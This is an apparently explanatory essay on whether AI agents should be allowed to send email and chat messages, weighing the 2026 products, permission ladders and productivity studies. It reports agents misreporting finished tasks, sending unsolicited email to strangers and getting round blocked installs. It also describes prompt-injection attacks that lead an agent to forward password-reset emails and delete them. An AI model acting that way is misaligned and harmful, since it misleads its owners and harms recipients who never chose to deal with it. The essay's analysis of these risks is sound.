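# Should AI agents be allowed to send messages to people yet?

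## What it means to give an agent a communication channel

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools over many steps, instead of only answering in a chat window. Some of those tools send messages to people. During 2026 the large AI companies released agents that can write email, post in workplace chat and answer customers. People disagree about whether agents should be allowed to do this yet. Some would wait for better evidence that agents behave reliably, some think the benefits already justify it, and others would allow it gradually, starting with drafts that a person sends.

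In this debate, a communication channel is any route by which an agent's words reach someone other than its owner, such as email, chat, text messages, phone calls or public posts. The owner is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions. The recipient is anyone who gets the agent's message, including people who never agreed to deal with an agent. The owner is usually not the company that supplies the language model, but recipients can easily miss this distinction.

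The best-known personal agents in late 2026 all come from large AI companies. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September and in Britain in November. OpenAI launched its "dots" on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes them working inside companies' Slack and Teams channels. Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as still a preview, with a waiting list for American subscribers, and lists xAI's Grok Bot as a competitor. Google's Gemini Spark had just become "Tasks" when the technology columnist M.G. Siegler compared several of these services on 25 November in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026). He found Duet the most useful for keeping track of his inbox, and thought that Google should be the best at this because it owns Gmail, but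 was not. There is also OpenClaw, open-source software that anyone can use to run an agent on their own machine.

### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do at its best or on a typical attempt. Reliability is how consistently it does the right thing across repeated attempts, unusual cases and hostile input, including prompt injection (text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions). An agent that writes a good email 99 times in 100 will look finished in a demonstration. But if it sends fifty emails a day, it will send a bad one about every two days on average, and its success rate doesn't show whether that email will contain a clumsy greeting or send a confidential file to the wrong firm.

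Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding or checking each step. An owner can change this without changing the model. The agent with the one-in-a-hundred fault does little damage while a person reads every draft with care, but could do a good deal when nobody reads them. The two sides can therefore disagree about the same agent because they assume different levels of autonomy. Someone can admire everything it does in a demonstration and still oppose letting it send messages, while a supporter may concede that it makes errors but think a person's check makes them tolerable.

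In 2025, Reuth Mirsky of Tufts University proposed a scale of autonomy with six levels, from L0 (none) to L5 (full). She is also one of the researchers behind an experiment in which twenty people spent two weeks interacting with OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, and trying to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment, uses her scale and focuses on the difference between L2 and L3. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

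The researchers write that their own agents "appear to operate" at L2. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but did not understand their own limits well enough to recognise reliably when to defer to the owner. L3 requires an agent to monitor its own boundaries and start the handover, so getting stuck and waiting does not qualify. The agents did sometimes refer a suspicious email to their owners, but not consistently.

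These same L2 agents had unrestricted access to their machines' command line and no limits on which tools they used. So nothing in the software stops an owner from giving an agent more freedom than its ability to recognize its own limits warrants.

### Four arrangements, and what the recipient sees

"The agent can send messages" describes at least four different situations.

In the mildest form, the owner instructs the agent through a messaging app. OpenAI added this for dots in October, and Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) quotes the company as saying "your dot can only text you". The owner sees an ordinary text thread, and nobody else sees anything. But the app an owner uses to give instructions doesn't reliably show whom the agent can contact. People can also instruct Muse through WhatsApp, and Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists sending an email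 among the tasks it will carry out once the owner approves.

When an agent writes from its owner's email account, the recipient sees the owner's name and address, and unless someone adds a notice, nothing distinguishes the message from one the owner typed. In August, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that Anthropic's Claude could write and send email from a Google Workspace user's Gmail without asking for permission. Siegler lets agents sort his inbox but rejects every reply they draft, because he wants to know what they are telling people "in my name".

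An agent can also have its own email address. Muse got an @muse.ai address in November, and menow.fr's *Muse reçoit sa propre adresse mail pour agir à votre place* explains that this mailbox is separate from the owner's. The owner can forward selected messages to the agent without giving it access to the rest of their inbox, as Bell (2026) also notes in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*. People the agent writes to see an unfamiliar sender, and how much more they learn depends on whoever set the agent up.

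A well-documented case comes from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several agents open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, one of them emailed Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the address ended in agentvillage.org, and the email ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. Many senders would disclose less, but people were still confused about who owned the agent. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, came across several who were outraged at Anthropic, which had made the model but had no part in running the experiment.

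Finally, an agent can answer customers on behalf of a company. Meta sells a product for this called Meta Business Agent, and its *Conversations 2026* (2026) claims that more than a million businesses already use it on WhatsApp and Messenger. The customer sees a chat with the business, and the agent replies in the business's tone and the customer's language. It can recommend products, book appointments and close a sale, and the business decides when a member of staff steps in. In this case the recipient has usually written to the company first, but may not have expected an agent to reply.

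### From instruction to inbox

OpenClaw is a convenient example because its parts are easy to tell apart. Its central part, the gateway, is a program that connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, memory files, tools and a scheduler. Suppose the owner types "ask the supplier to move Thursday's delivery to Friday" into Discord, a chat service. The gateway passes this message to the model along with several text files containing the agent's persona, its operating instructions and some facts about the user. It adds those files on every turn because the model has no other lasting record of who it is working for.

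A language model can only produce text. Part of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. A tool call for sending an email, for example, specifies the address, subject and body. The email isn't sent until ordinary software carries out the request.

That gap leaves room for a permission check, which in Muse is done by a separate system called Sentinel. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* explains that Muse can propose an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. A check that holds an action until a person accepts it is called an approval gate. OpenClaw was much looser in its early months. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that does security research, found in February that OpenClaw required no approval for sending data out, and that its available tools included email and messaging.

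If the call goes through, a mail program signs in with the account's stored credentials and passes the message to a mail service, which was ProtonMail for the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. The message then travels like any other email. The receiving service can check whether it came from the domain in its sender address, but has no comparable way to check whether a person or a program wrote it.

The mail program then returns a result, and the model writes a report for the owner. This report is also model output, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the email. Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases in which an agent reported a task complete while the state of the system showed otherwise. An owner who wants to know whether a message went out should check the Sent folder.

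### Messages without a fresh request

This sequence can begin without anyone typing anything. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw's gateway starts a turn that its developers call a heartbeat. It prompts the model to go through a checklist file and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed all-clear phrase, which the gateway doesn't forward to the owner. Otherwise the agent can act immediately, for instance by replying to an email.

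Scheduled tasks, which programmers call cron jobs, run at set times. A typical one sends a briefing at seven every morning. Each task can run in its own session and deliver the result to a particular channel.

With either mechanism, the owner gives a standing instruction once, and the agent later sends individual messages whose wording the owner may never have seen. The agent can also edit its own files, including the checklist, so it could in principle give itself more work.

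In the experiment, the agents made little use of this freedom, and people started most of what they did. Heartbeats and scheduled tasks were buggy, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues installed a newer version on 10 February that fixed some of the problems, but they still saw no agent use these mechanisms to pursue a goal unless a person had explicitly told it to.

That was one piece of new software in one month, but by the autumn the ability to act unprompted had become a selling point. Claude Duet can check a user's accounts every few hours and make contact only when something needs approval or attention, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* (2026). These unrequested messages go to the user, who can ignore them, but the same timer could as easily trigger a message to a customer.

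### A browser or a command line is a channel too

Owners cannot safely assume that an agent without an email tool is unable to send email. The AI Village agents had Google accounts and used Gmail the way a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Willison recovered the logs of the message to Pike. The agent had found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which exposes the author's email. It then filled in the recipient, subject and body over several short sessions, pressed Send, and confirmed that the count in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The first and last log entries are six minutes apart.

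A shell, the text window in which people type commands to a computer, is also a communication channel, because an agent can use it to run a mail program or post to a website.

After complaints about the Pike email, AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith said his team had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages. Willison at first thought this was a poor remedy, since the team could have switched off the agents' accounts. He later realized that the agents had the use of a whole computer, so unless someone told them not to email people, they could get around a closed account by "registering for a free webmail account elsewhere".

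In early 2026, an agent could set up its own email, but with difficulty. *Agents of Chaos* describes researchers encouraging their agents to open ProtonMail accounts, which took a great deal of human help. It also describes an agent that set up an email service entirely by itself, researching providers and working through its mistakes over hours. Better models have probably made this easier, though mail providers have their own reasons to block automated sign-ups.

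Removing the mail tool is not enough to stop an agent from sending messages. Someone also has to control what the agent's computer can reach. Sentinel is one such control, since it governs Muse's access to the internet as well as to connected services.

### How sending differs from other actions

If an agent moves a calendar entry to the wrong day, the owner can move it back, but the owner no longer controls a message once the agent has sent it. According to menow.fr's summary, Meta warns that the recipient may keep or forward the message, and that asking the agent to undo the action won't delete that copy. The owner can send a correction, but by then the recipient has read the original and may have acted on it.

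Deleting a file can be as final as sending a message, but the two differ in who bears the mistake. When an agent wipes a folder, the loss falls mostly on the owner, who chose to run the agent. A bad message affects people who made no such choice, such as Pike or the supplier who gets a muddled request about Thursday's delivery.

A message also carries the authority of whoever appears to have sent it. An email from a manager's account can read as approval for a purchase, and the supplier may ship the goods before the manager knows the email exists. Siegler also wondered what an agent's reply might be signing him up for. The four arrangements differ a good deal in how much authority an agent's message carries. A message from an unknown @muse.ai address carries little weight with a stranger, while one from the owner's account carries the owner's full authority. A company's agent that can close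 sales may commit the company to a deal it must honour.

### The ladder of permission

Owners have more choices than sending or silence. In outline, the steps are these:

- **Read:** the agent can see messages and cannot write any.
- **Draft:** the agent prepares a message, and a person has to send it.
- **Send after approval:** software holds each message until a person accepts it.
- **Send to an allowlist:** the agent sends without a check, but only to a fixed list of addresses or channels.
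- **Send freely:** the agent writes to anyone, and nobody checks the individual message.

The draft step is now common. Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web* reports that ChatGPT users have been able to edit a draft and send it without leaving the conversation since June. Playtech's *Gmail devine mai inteligent și pentru utilizatorii fără abonamente AI* (2026) covers Google's extension of Gmail's "Help me write" to all Workspace customers in November. In both products, a person can change the text before it is sent.

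Claude Duet belongs one step up. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic as saying that it "is designed to ask before it sends a message", though a statement of design is weaker evidence than a record of use. Muse covers several steps, because its owner can let it read email but send nothing, have it ask before each message, or, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), let it take some actions without asking each time. The text line between a dot and its owner amounts to an allowlist with one name on it. OpenClaw was at the top, as MITRE found it in February, and so was Claude in Gmail if TechRadar's description is right.

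The order of the middle steps is open to argument. An approval gate controls what the agent says but not whom it writes to, and an allowlist does the reverse. The allowlist may well be safer for a team whose agent posts routine updates to six colleagues, but it almost certainly is not for a law firm whose clients are all on the list.

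## The case for withholding the power to send

People who hold the restrictive view would stop at the draft step for now. An agent could read mail and write replies, but a person would have to send them. Put together from several authors, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents write bad messages at a rate that nobody has measured well.
2. Nobody can take back a message once an agent has sent it.
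3. Part of the harm falls on people who had no say in whether to run the agent.
4. An agent that only writes drafts keeps most of the benefit.
5. So agents should not send messages until there is good evidence that they do it reliably.

The claims about error rates and about drafting are empirical, and either could prove false. The claim that nobody can take back a sent message is close to a plain fact. The claim about outsiders is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure the burden that bad messages place on recipients, but whether that burden should count for more than the owner's is a moral question.

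The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that when nobody can undo an action or say how risky it is, whoever wants to take it should supply the evidence. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject this assumption, because waiting has drawbacks too.

### How firm the empirical premises are

The available figures on how often agents go wrong are hard to use. In *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, Cawley (2026) reported in September that the incidents had affected the firms' business or customers. The figure probably comes from a vendor, since TechRadar tags the story with the name of Dataiku, which sells AI software. It is also a share of firms, so a firm whose agent misbehaved once in a million actions counts the same as one whose agent misbehaves daily.

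Counts of errors in messages that agents actually sent are rarer. AI Village's own review, which Willison quotes, found errors in most of the roughly 300 emails that its agents sent to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. That rate is alarming, but it comes from one unusual project and from models that are now about a year old. Repeated trials of current models, including some in which outsiders try to mislead them, would be a much better test.

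The premise that drafting keeps most of the benefit is plausible for a busy inbox but weak for a customer service line. If a manager takes five minutes to write a reply and thirty seconds to check one, drafting saves four and a half minutes, or 90% of what the agent would save by sending the reply itself. But a shop that wants an agent to answer customers at three in the morning gains almost nothing if a person has to be awake to press Send.

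### The conditional version

Much of the opposition to agents sending messages is to their doing it now. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, finds the idea of an email assistant very appealing, but in *Agentic Email* (2026) he calls it "deeply scary" to set one up "right now".

One argument for withholding the power to send is that agents are easily tricked. An agent with full access to an email account has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Fowler adds that many services reset passwords by email. An attacker who tricks the agent into forwarding a reset email and then deleting it from the inbox could take over the owner's account with that service before the owner notices.

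Fowler describes a set-up that someone told him about and that he thinks avoids the worst of this. The agent runs in a sandbox with read-only access to the mail and no internet connection. It writes its suggested replies to a file, which a person reviews. The file is plain text because a formatted email can contain instructions that the reviewer doesn't see. Taken literally, the ban on internet access rules out any model that runs on its maker's servers, unless the sandbox allows that one connection.

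Fowler admits that such an agent is "far less capable than full agentic email". He also admits that he might be alarmist, and that when he wrote in February 2026 he had heard of no major breach from agentic email. He replies that attackers may not have started yet. That was reasonable when few people were using these agents, but it becomes less persuasive with each year that many people use them and nothing serious happens.

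Other warnings that month were about a single product, OpenClaw. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wanted companies to ban it altogether. "There is no security model," he said in CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026). But he also looked forward to experimenting with it himself over the weekend. He objected to having it on company systems "at this point in time", but evidently not to the idea of such an agent.

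Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, gave similar advice. According to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs*, it called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". CSO Online lists the steps that Gartner recommended:

- Block OpenClaw downloads and traffic immediately, which also helps to identify employees who try to get round the controls.
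- Replace any company passwords and keys that OpenClaw has accessed.
- Allow OpenClaw only on isolated virtual machines that do no live work, with throwaway credentials.
- Prohibit any "skills", the add-ons that extend what OpenClaw can do, unless someone has vetted them.

Much of this concerns faults that developers can fix, such as keeping credentials in plain text, and none of it is an objection to agents sending messages as such. R&D World's *Open season* reports that one OpenClaw release in February dealt with more than 40 security flaws.

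Gartner's position then softened, or at least became more detailed. Gartner's *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language webinar recorded on 11 May, covers how to use OpenClaw safely and cites employees' increasingly urgent demand for it. Two weeks later, Gartner (2026) issued a press release that criticized companies for treating agents as "either locked down or fully trusted" and recommended four levels of control. Gartner puts agents that draft email at the second level, where they can read data but not change anything, and agents that send messages at the third, where a person approves every action. At the fourth level, agents act alone within set limits.

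In the same release, the firm predicts that by 2027, 40% of large companies will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of weaknesses they discover only after something has gone wrong. The firm sells advice on the subject, and the release gives no method for the forecast. But the forecast describes the outcome that the conditional version is meant to prevent, in which a company learns about an agent's faults from the people the agent has written to.

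Writers were still making the security argument in the autumn. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece of 11 November, accepts that OpenClaw is very useful. "Privileged access" is the usual term for accounts with unusually wide powers, such as an administrator's. Muncaster (2026), in *Agentic Threats*, had made the same comparison in June. Companies usually limit and monitor administrators rather than ban them, so this seems a milder demand than those security analysts were making in February.

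### The principled version

Willison objects instead to letting agents send unsolicited email to real people "without any human review". He thought AI Village had missed this point when it discussed the errors in its agents' emails. Mistakes were bound to happen, he wrote, but deciding to contact a stranger and take up some of their day "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

Suppose that by 2028 an agent writes more accurately and tactfully than its owner, and that nobody can trick it into leaking anything. Fowler's reasons for waiting would no longer apply, but Willison's would be as good as they were in 2025, because they don't depend on the agent making errors. Rob Pike was furious about the Christmas email even though it described his career more or less correctly.

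The principled version of the argument concerns unsolicited messages to strangers, so it doesn't obviously apply to an agent that answers a customer who wrote first or tells a colleague that a meeting has moved. Someone could hold Willison's view and not object to most of what Meta's business agents do on WhatsApp.

It is also unclear how specific the human decision has to be. The people behind AI Village decided that their agents should do random acts of kindness, but the agents chose Pike. At the other extreme, an owner who tells an agent to email ten named suppliers has clearly decided to contact those ten. An owner who looks at only the first few names on an agent's list of 200 before approving it falls somewhere in between. Willison accepts an approval gate only if the person using it is really deciding, but he doesn't say where he would draw the line.

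People could also hold the principled version of the objection for two different reasons. One is that an agent's unsolicited email takes no effort to send but some effort to read. In that case the problem is volume, which a limit of five messages a day might solve, so the objection becomes a practical one again. The other is that no person thought the stranger worth writing to, which no limit will fix. From his wording, Willison seems to mean mostly the second, though he also complains about wasted time.

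### Risk and control

Four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face make a more general case for caution in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They argue that an agent becomes riskier for people as its user hands over more control. Their scale has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between set paths, then picks which tools to use and how, and then decides when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code, and they call only this level "fully autonomous".

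An agent with an ordinary email tool is therefore only semi-autonomous on this scale, even if nobody checks what it sends. The researchers think that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and what people still control. So anyone who cites the paper as an argument against all agents that send email overstates its conclusion.

It applies much better to OpenClaw, which can write and run its own code when it has a command line. The researchers point out that below the top level, developers control what code an agent can reach and can limit a security failure, for example by blocking the agent's communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block. If they are right, withholding the power to send is less dependable for the agents that worry people most than for those that are already fairly limited.

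The researchers collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then judged how each changes as agents gain autonomy. Risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each increase in autonomy. Accuracy is also at risk, since a simple agent may choose the wrong tool, while in a longer task one error can cause several more. But they found that the benefits for efficiency and helpfulness to the user grow too.

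This analysis is careful, but it identifies only whether risk rises or falls, not by how much. It therefore can't show that letting agents send messages, instead of only drafting them, adds more risk than benefit.

Their remarks on trust also raise a problem for the conditional version. People are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time, so the better an agent's drafts become, the less carefully its owner may read them. Gartner has the same concern about agents that only draft. In the researchers' own example of human control, from 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and staff discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Someone reviewing an email draft often has nothing to compare it with, unless they look up the facts themselves.

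### How long "not yet" lasts

Critics of the conditional version can reasonably ask when agents would be allowed to send messages. Neither Fowler nor Mogull says what would change his mind. Mitchell and colleagues call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, but don't set a standard that an agent would have to meet. If every incident is a reason to wait, and every month without one means only that attackers haven't started, no evidence could count in the agent's favour.

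There is a practical problem as well, because an agent that never sends anything can't build up a record of sending well.

The best reply is to name a threshold in advance. For instance, a company could let its agent confirm appointments on its own once staff have sent 2,000 of its drafts in a row without making a significant correction. That record would be useful but incomplete evidence, because it wouldn't show how the agent handles replies to messages it sent unsupervised.

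Permission to send may still need to depend on the worst an agent could do rather than on how many errors it makes. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, suggests that owners should at least ask, "what's the worst my agent can do and is that OK?" An agent that can only confirm appointments passes that test fairly easily, but one that can write to anybody and has access to years of private email may fail it however rarely it errs.

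This objection succeeds against anyone who would withhold the power to send until agents are reliable but doesn't say how reliable they must be. It does not defeat a version of the case that states a threshold, and it does not apply to the version based on principle, which was meant to be permanent.

### People send bad messages too

Employees email the wrong person, lose their tempers and promise things they shouldn't. If an agent makes these mistakes less often than the person it replaces, keeping the person seems to make things worse for everyone, including recipients. Mitchell and colleagues concede that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect agents as they do people, which could make customer support more consistent, although the underlying models have inconsistencies of their own.

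One reply is that agents send far more messages than people do. This matters when nobody would otherwise have written those messages, as with the email to Pike. An employee who sends 40 emails a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes about two mistakes in a working week. An agent with the same error rate that sends 4,000 a day makes 40 mistakes a day, but so would a hundred employees doing the same work.

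A better reply is that people's mistakes vary. A hundred employees will misunderstand a new refund policy in different ways, and some will ask a colleague, but a hundred copies of one agent may all misunderstand it in the same way on the same morning. Gartner warns that autonomous agents can act at a speed and scale that people can't keep up with, so it recommends automatic cut-offs and ways to reverse actions quickly. With email, a cut-off limits how many people get the wrong message but doesn't help those who already have it.

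Comparison with people still seems the right standard for the conditional version of this case, because it would be odd to demand perfection from an agent when people do the same job imperfectly. Supporters of that version can fairly insist on comparing the worst outcomes as well as the average ones, and on counting errors that happen all at once. If an agent does better than people on those terms too, they have no good reason left to keep it from sending messages.

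### Bans and unapproved tools

The most practical objection is that people will use agents whatever their employers say. Within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, the security company Token found that 22% of its customers had employees actively using it, according to CSO Online. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* advises companies not to ban it outright because a ban is hard to enforce. Employees can install OpenClaw without administrator rights, and it produces no distinctive network traffic for standard monitoring to detect.

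Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which sells AI software to companies, told R&D World about an employee who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to install an application after his company had blocked him from installing it himself. Greyling thinks that official AI projects are failing while "people are bringing their own AI to work". Gartner now makes a similar argument, that restricting simple agents too heavily "drives shadow development", meaning projects that the company doesn't know about.

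The evidence shows that unapproved use is common, but not that bans cause it. Token's figure doesn't separate companies that had forbidden OpenClaw from those that had never considered it. People also adopt software without permission when nobody has banned it, because it is useful. Measuring how much a ban adds to unapproved use would require comparing similar companies with and without one.

Still, a ban could do harm even if most people obey it. Suppose ten employees would each have used an approved agent, and under a ban nine of them use none. If the tenth runs an unapproved agent that is more than ten times as risky as the approved one, the company is worse off than it would have been without the ban. A gap that large is plausible when the approved agent can only write drafts and the unapproved one has a command line and the employee's passwords.

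But this is mainly an argument against banning agents, and the restrictive view is only that they shouldn't be allowed to send messages. A company can give its staff an approved agent that reads and drafts, so that they are much less tempted to install something else. It can also allow trials. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, suggested to CSO Online that companies run phased pilots on managed machines, separated from internal systems and closely monitored.

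How well this works depends on whether an agent that only drafts messages keeps most of the benefit. Sophos, a security company, thinks that OpenClaw is safe only in a disposable environment with no sensitive data, and that even experienced organisations would struggle to reduce the risk "while still retaining any productivity value". Fowler's boxed agent is more useful than one with no access to sensitive data, because it can read the owner's mail. If employees find even that too limited, some will probably go back to the agent that can send messages.

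## The case for letting agents send, and the gains measured so far

People who would already let agents send messages usually begin by pointing out how much office work consists of messages. If a business owner asks an agent to move Thursday's delivery, somebody has to write to the supplier. An agent that can only draft leaves the owner to find the message, read it and press Send, then do it all again if the supplier replies with a question. Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, told Reuters that she wants her company's agent "to complete the payment, to process the booking, to place the order" (*Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent*, 2026).

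Supporters add that customers want answers at any hour, and that checking every message uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Some also argue that people can learn how agents behave only by using them in real situations. Adam Binksmith gave this reason after the complaints about AI Village's email to Rob Pike. According to Willison, he said his team wanted to see how well agents perform real-world tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an in-person event. These tasks required contact with the outside world, so each agent got a Google Workspace account.

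Most people who want to restrict sending by agents accept that agents save time, but they claim that an agent that only writes drafts keeps most of that benefit. So supporters of letting agents send need to show how much of the benefit is lost when a person has to press Send, not just that AI helps people write faster.

### What the last step is worth

Suppose someone has 100 messages to answer, and each takes five minutes to write or one minute to check. Writing them all takes 500 minutes. If an agent drafts them and the person only checks them, the work takes 100 minutes, which saves 400. Letting the agent send them unchecked saves the remaining 100 minutes. With these invented figures, drafting alone provides 80% of the possible saving.

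How much of the time saved comes from drafting, and how much from sending without a check, depends on how long checking takes compared with writing. If the person has to look up each customer's order before approving the reply, checking might take four minutes. Drafting then saves only 100 of the 500 minutes, and sending without a check would save the other 400.

Those minutes of checking also prevent some mistakes. If two drafts in 100 are bad and the reader catches both, then at a minute per message, each catch takes 50 minutes. That is a long time to spend preventing a clumsy greeting, but very little to keep a confidential file from going to the wrong firm. The check is worth less if the reader misses a bad draft, which may happen after approving dozens of good ones in a row.

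When messages arrive at night, counting only the minutes people spend checking an agent's replies understates the gain from letting it send them itself. Suppose six customers write to a shop between midnight and eight in the morning. Checking the replies takes six minutes in total, but someone has to be at work for all eight hours to check them as they come in.

Checking an agent's drafts becomes expensive at high volume, even when it stays the same share of the work. At one minute each, checking 10,000 messages a day takes about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. Writing the replies would have taken 104 people, so having the agent draft them still saves 80% of the work. But a company that has cut the work from 104 jobs to 21 will probably want to cut the rest, and a small company that can't pay 21 people can't offer the service at all.

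When an owner must approve each message, waiting for approval delays long exchanges more than the checking itself does. An agent that arranges a meeting between four busy people might send a dozen messages, each depending on the reply to the one before. If the owner looks at the drafts every two hours, each draft waits an hour on average, so messages that take twelve minutes to check delay the meeting by about twelve hours. Approving drafts is hardly possible on a phone call, since nobody can check each sentence before the agent speaks it.

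These points apply only weakly to an office worker who answers email at a desk during the day. The example's 80% seems a reasonable guess for that person, and a smaller gain from sending has to justify the full risk.

### Meta's claims for its Business Agent

Meta sells its Business Agent to companies that deal with customers by chat, which have to handle night hours, high volume and long exchanges. Its advertising tells businesses that they can "10X or 100X your output" and serve customers as if they had an infinite team, but gives no method for these figures. Reuters reported at the launch in June that the million businesses said to be using the agent already were using earlier chatbot versions. The figure therefore shows that companies like automatic replies, but not that a million of them have let an agent close sales.

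Meta's *Beyond chatbots*, a brochure for executives, is more specific:

- Movida, a car rental company, turned 14.9% of enquiries into bookings in the fourth week of a test, compared with a previous record of 9.7%. The agent resolved 85% of conversations without help from staff.
- At Sem Parar, which handles road tolls, 70% of drivers who started a payment in the chat completed it.
- Trendyol, an online retailer, had a median response time of less than seven seconds.

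The results are "self-reported and not identifiably repeatable", according to a footnote. Movida's figure compares one week with the company's own past, so a busy season or a discount could explain some of the rise. Movida could have ruled this out by randomly assigning customers to the agent or its usual service during the same week. A high share of conversations without staff is also ambiguous, because a customer who gives up may look much like one who is satisfied. Trendyol's response time is the easiest claim to believe, and an agent that only drafts messages couldn't match it.

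The brochure also makes a commercial argument against checking, claiming that manual handoffs between an AI system and the action it recommends reduce the return on investment. It cites figures from Forrester, a research firm, showing that 75% of business leaders have adopted agents but only 15% see returns. Meta, which sells the product that would remove the handoffs, blames the gap on poor infrastructure and on people still having to carry the agent's work from one step to the next. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if agents weren't yet good enough to be left alone.

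Days before the launch, hackers got a different Meta agent, its support chatbot, to give them access to well-known people's Instagram accounts. Gleit told Reuters that the agent was not at fault and had exposed a bug in a separate technical check. Even if she is right, the hackers found the bug because they could reach it through the agent.

### Experiments in which AI drafts and a person sends

Independent evidence is much stronger for gains from drafting than for Meta's claims. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant at different times, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers became faster and did better work, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

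A larger experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba found a much smaller effect on speed. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. The company randomly chose half of the workers to receive an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Workers could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

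Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds. Workers used it in only about a fifth of chats, so the researchers also estimated the effect of actually using it, and found that it shortened chats by 4.2%. Customers gave slightly better ratings, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days (38% did).

The assistant was built to help workers identify the customer's issue, and workers with access did so 8.2% faster. But that stage took only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Much of the rest was spent waiting for customers to reply, or for sellers and internal systems to approve a refund. An agent that sent its own messages would have to wait for them too. It would save more of the worker's time, which matters a lot to the company, but the customer might not notice much difference during the day.

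Ni and colleagues suggest that customers came back as often as before because workers using the assistant still had no authority to offer anything new. The company's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same. An agent with permission to send would face the same limit unless the company also let it grant refunds. So part of what supporters hope to gain from sending depends on also giving the agent authority over money, which has its own risks.

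Among the fifth of workers with the highest ratings before the experiment, access to the assistant lowered the average rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and made customers slightly more likely to return with the same issue. These workers handled several chats at once, and they seem to have spent longer away from each one when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked, though they call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, the example of 100 messages leaves out the possibility that a skilled person may lose more from the interruption than the draft saves.

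Workers also sent drafts unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, and the share they sent unchanged rose over the four weeks. Some of these workers may have read each draft carefully and found nothing to correct. But if a worker only clicks "send", letting an agent draft messages is less different in practice from letting it send them than it sounds.

The main evidence on ordinary office email comes from a study of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into its email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large companies for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, got access to Copilot. Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access reduced this by 1.3 hours. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the researchers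 estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%.

Copilot also summarises long email threads and picks out messages that need a reply, so not all of that saving came from drafting. An earlier report on the project, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found that workers who used Copilot spent half an hour less a week reading email. They replied to as many conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster, so they don't seem to have saved time by ignoring people. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they chose the workers at random and measured time from software logs, which makes the result more credible than a customer testimonial.

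These results favour the restrictive view more than the case for letting agents send. A worker who saves 3.6 hours a week on email while still pressing Send already benefits a lot. None of these experiments had the software send the same messages unchecked, so they can't show how many more hours that would have saved.

### Experiments in which AI makes the contact itself

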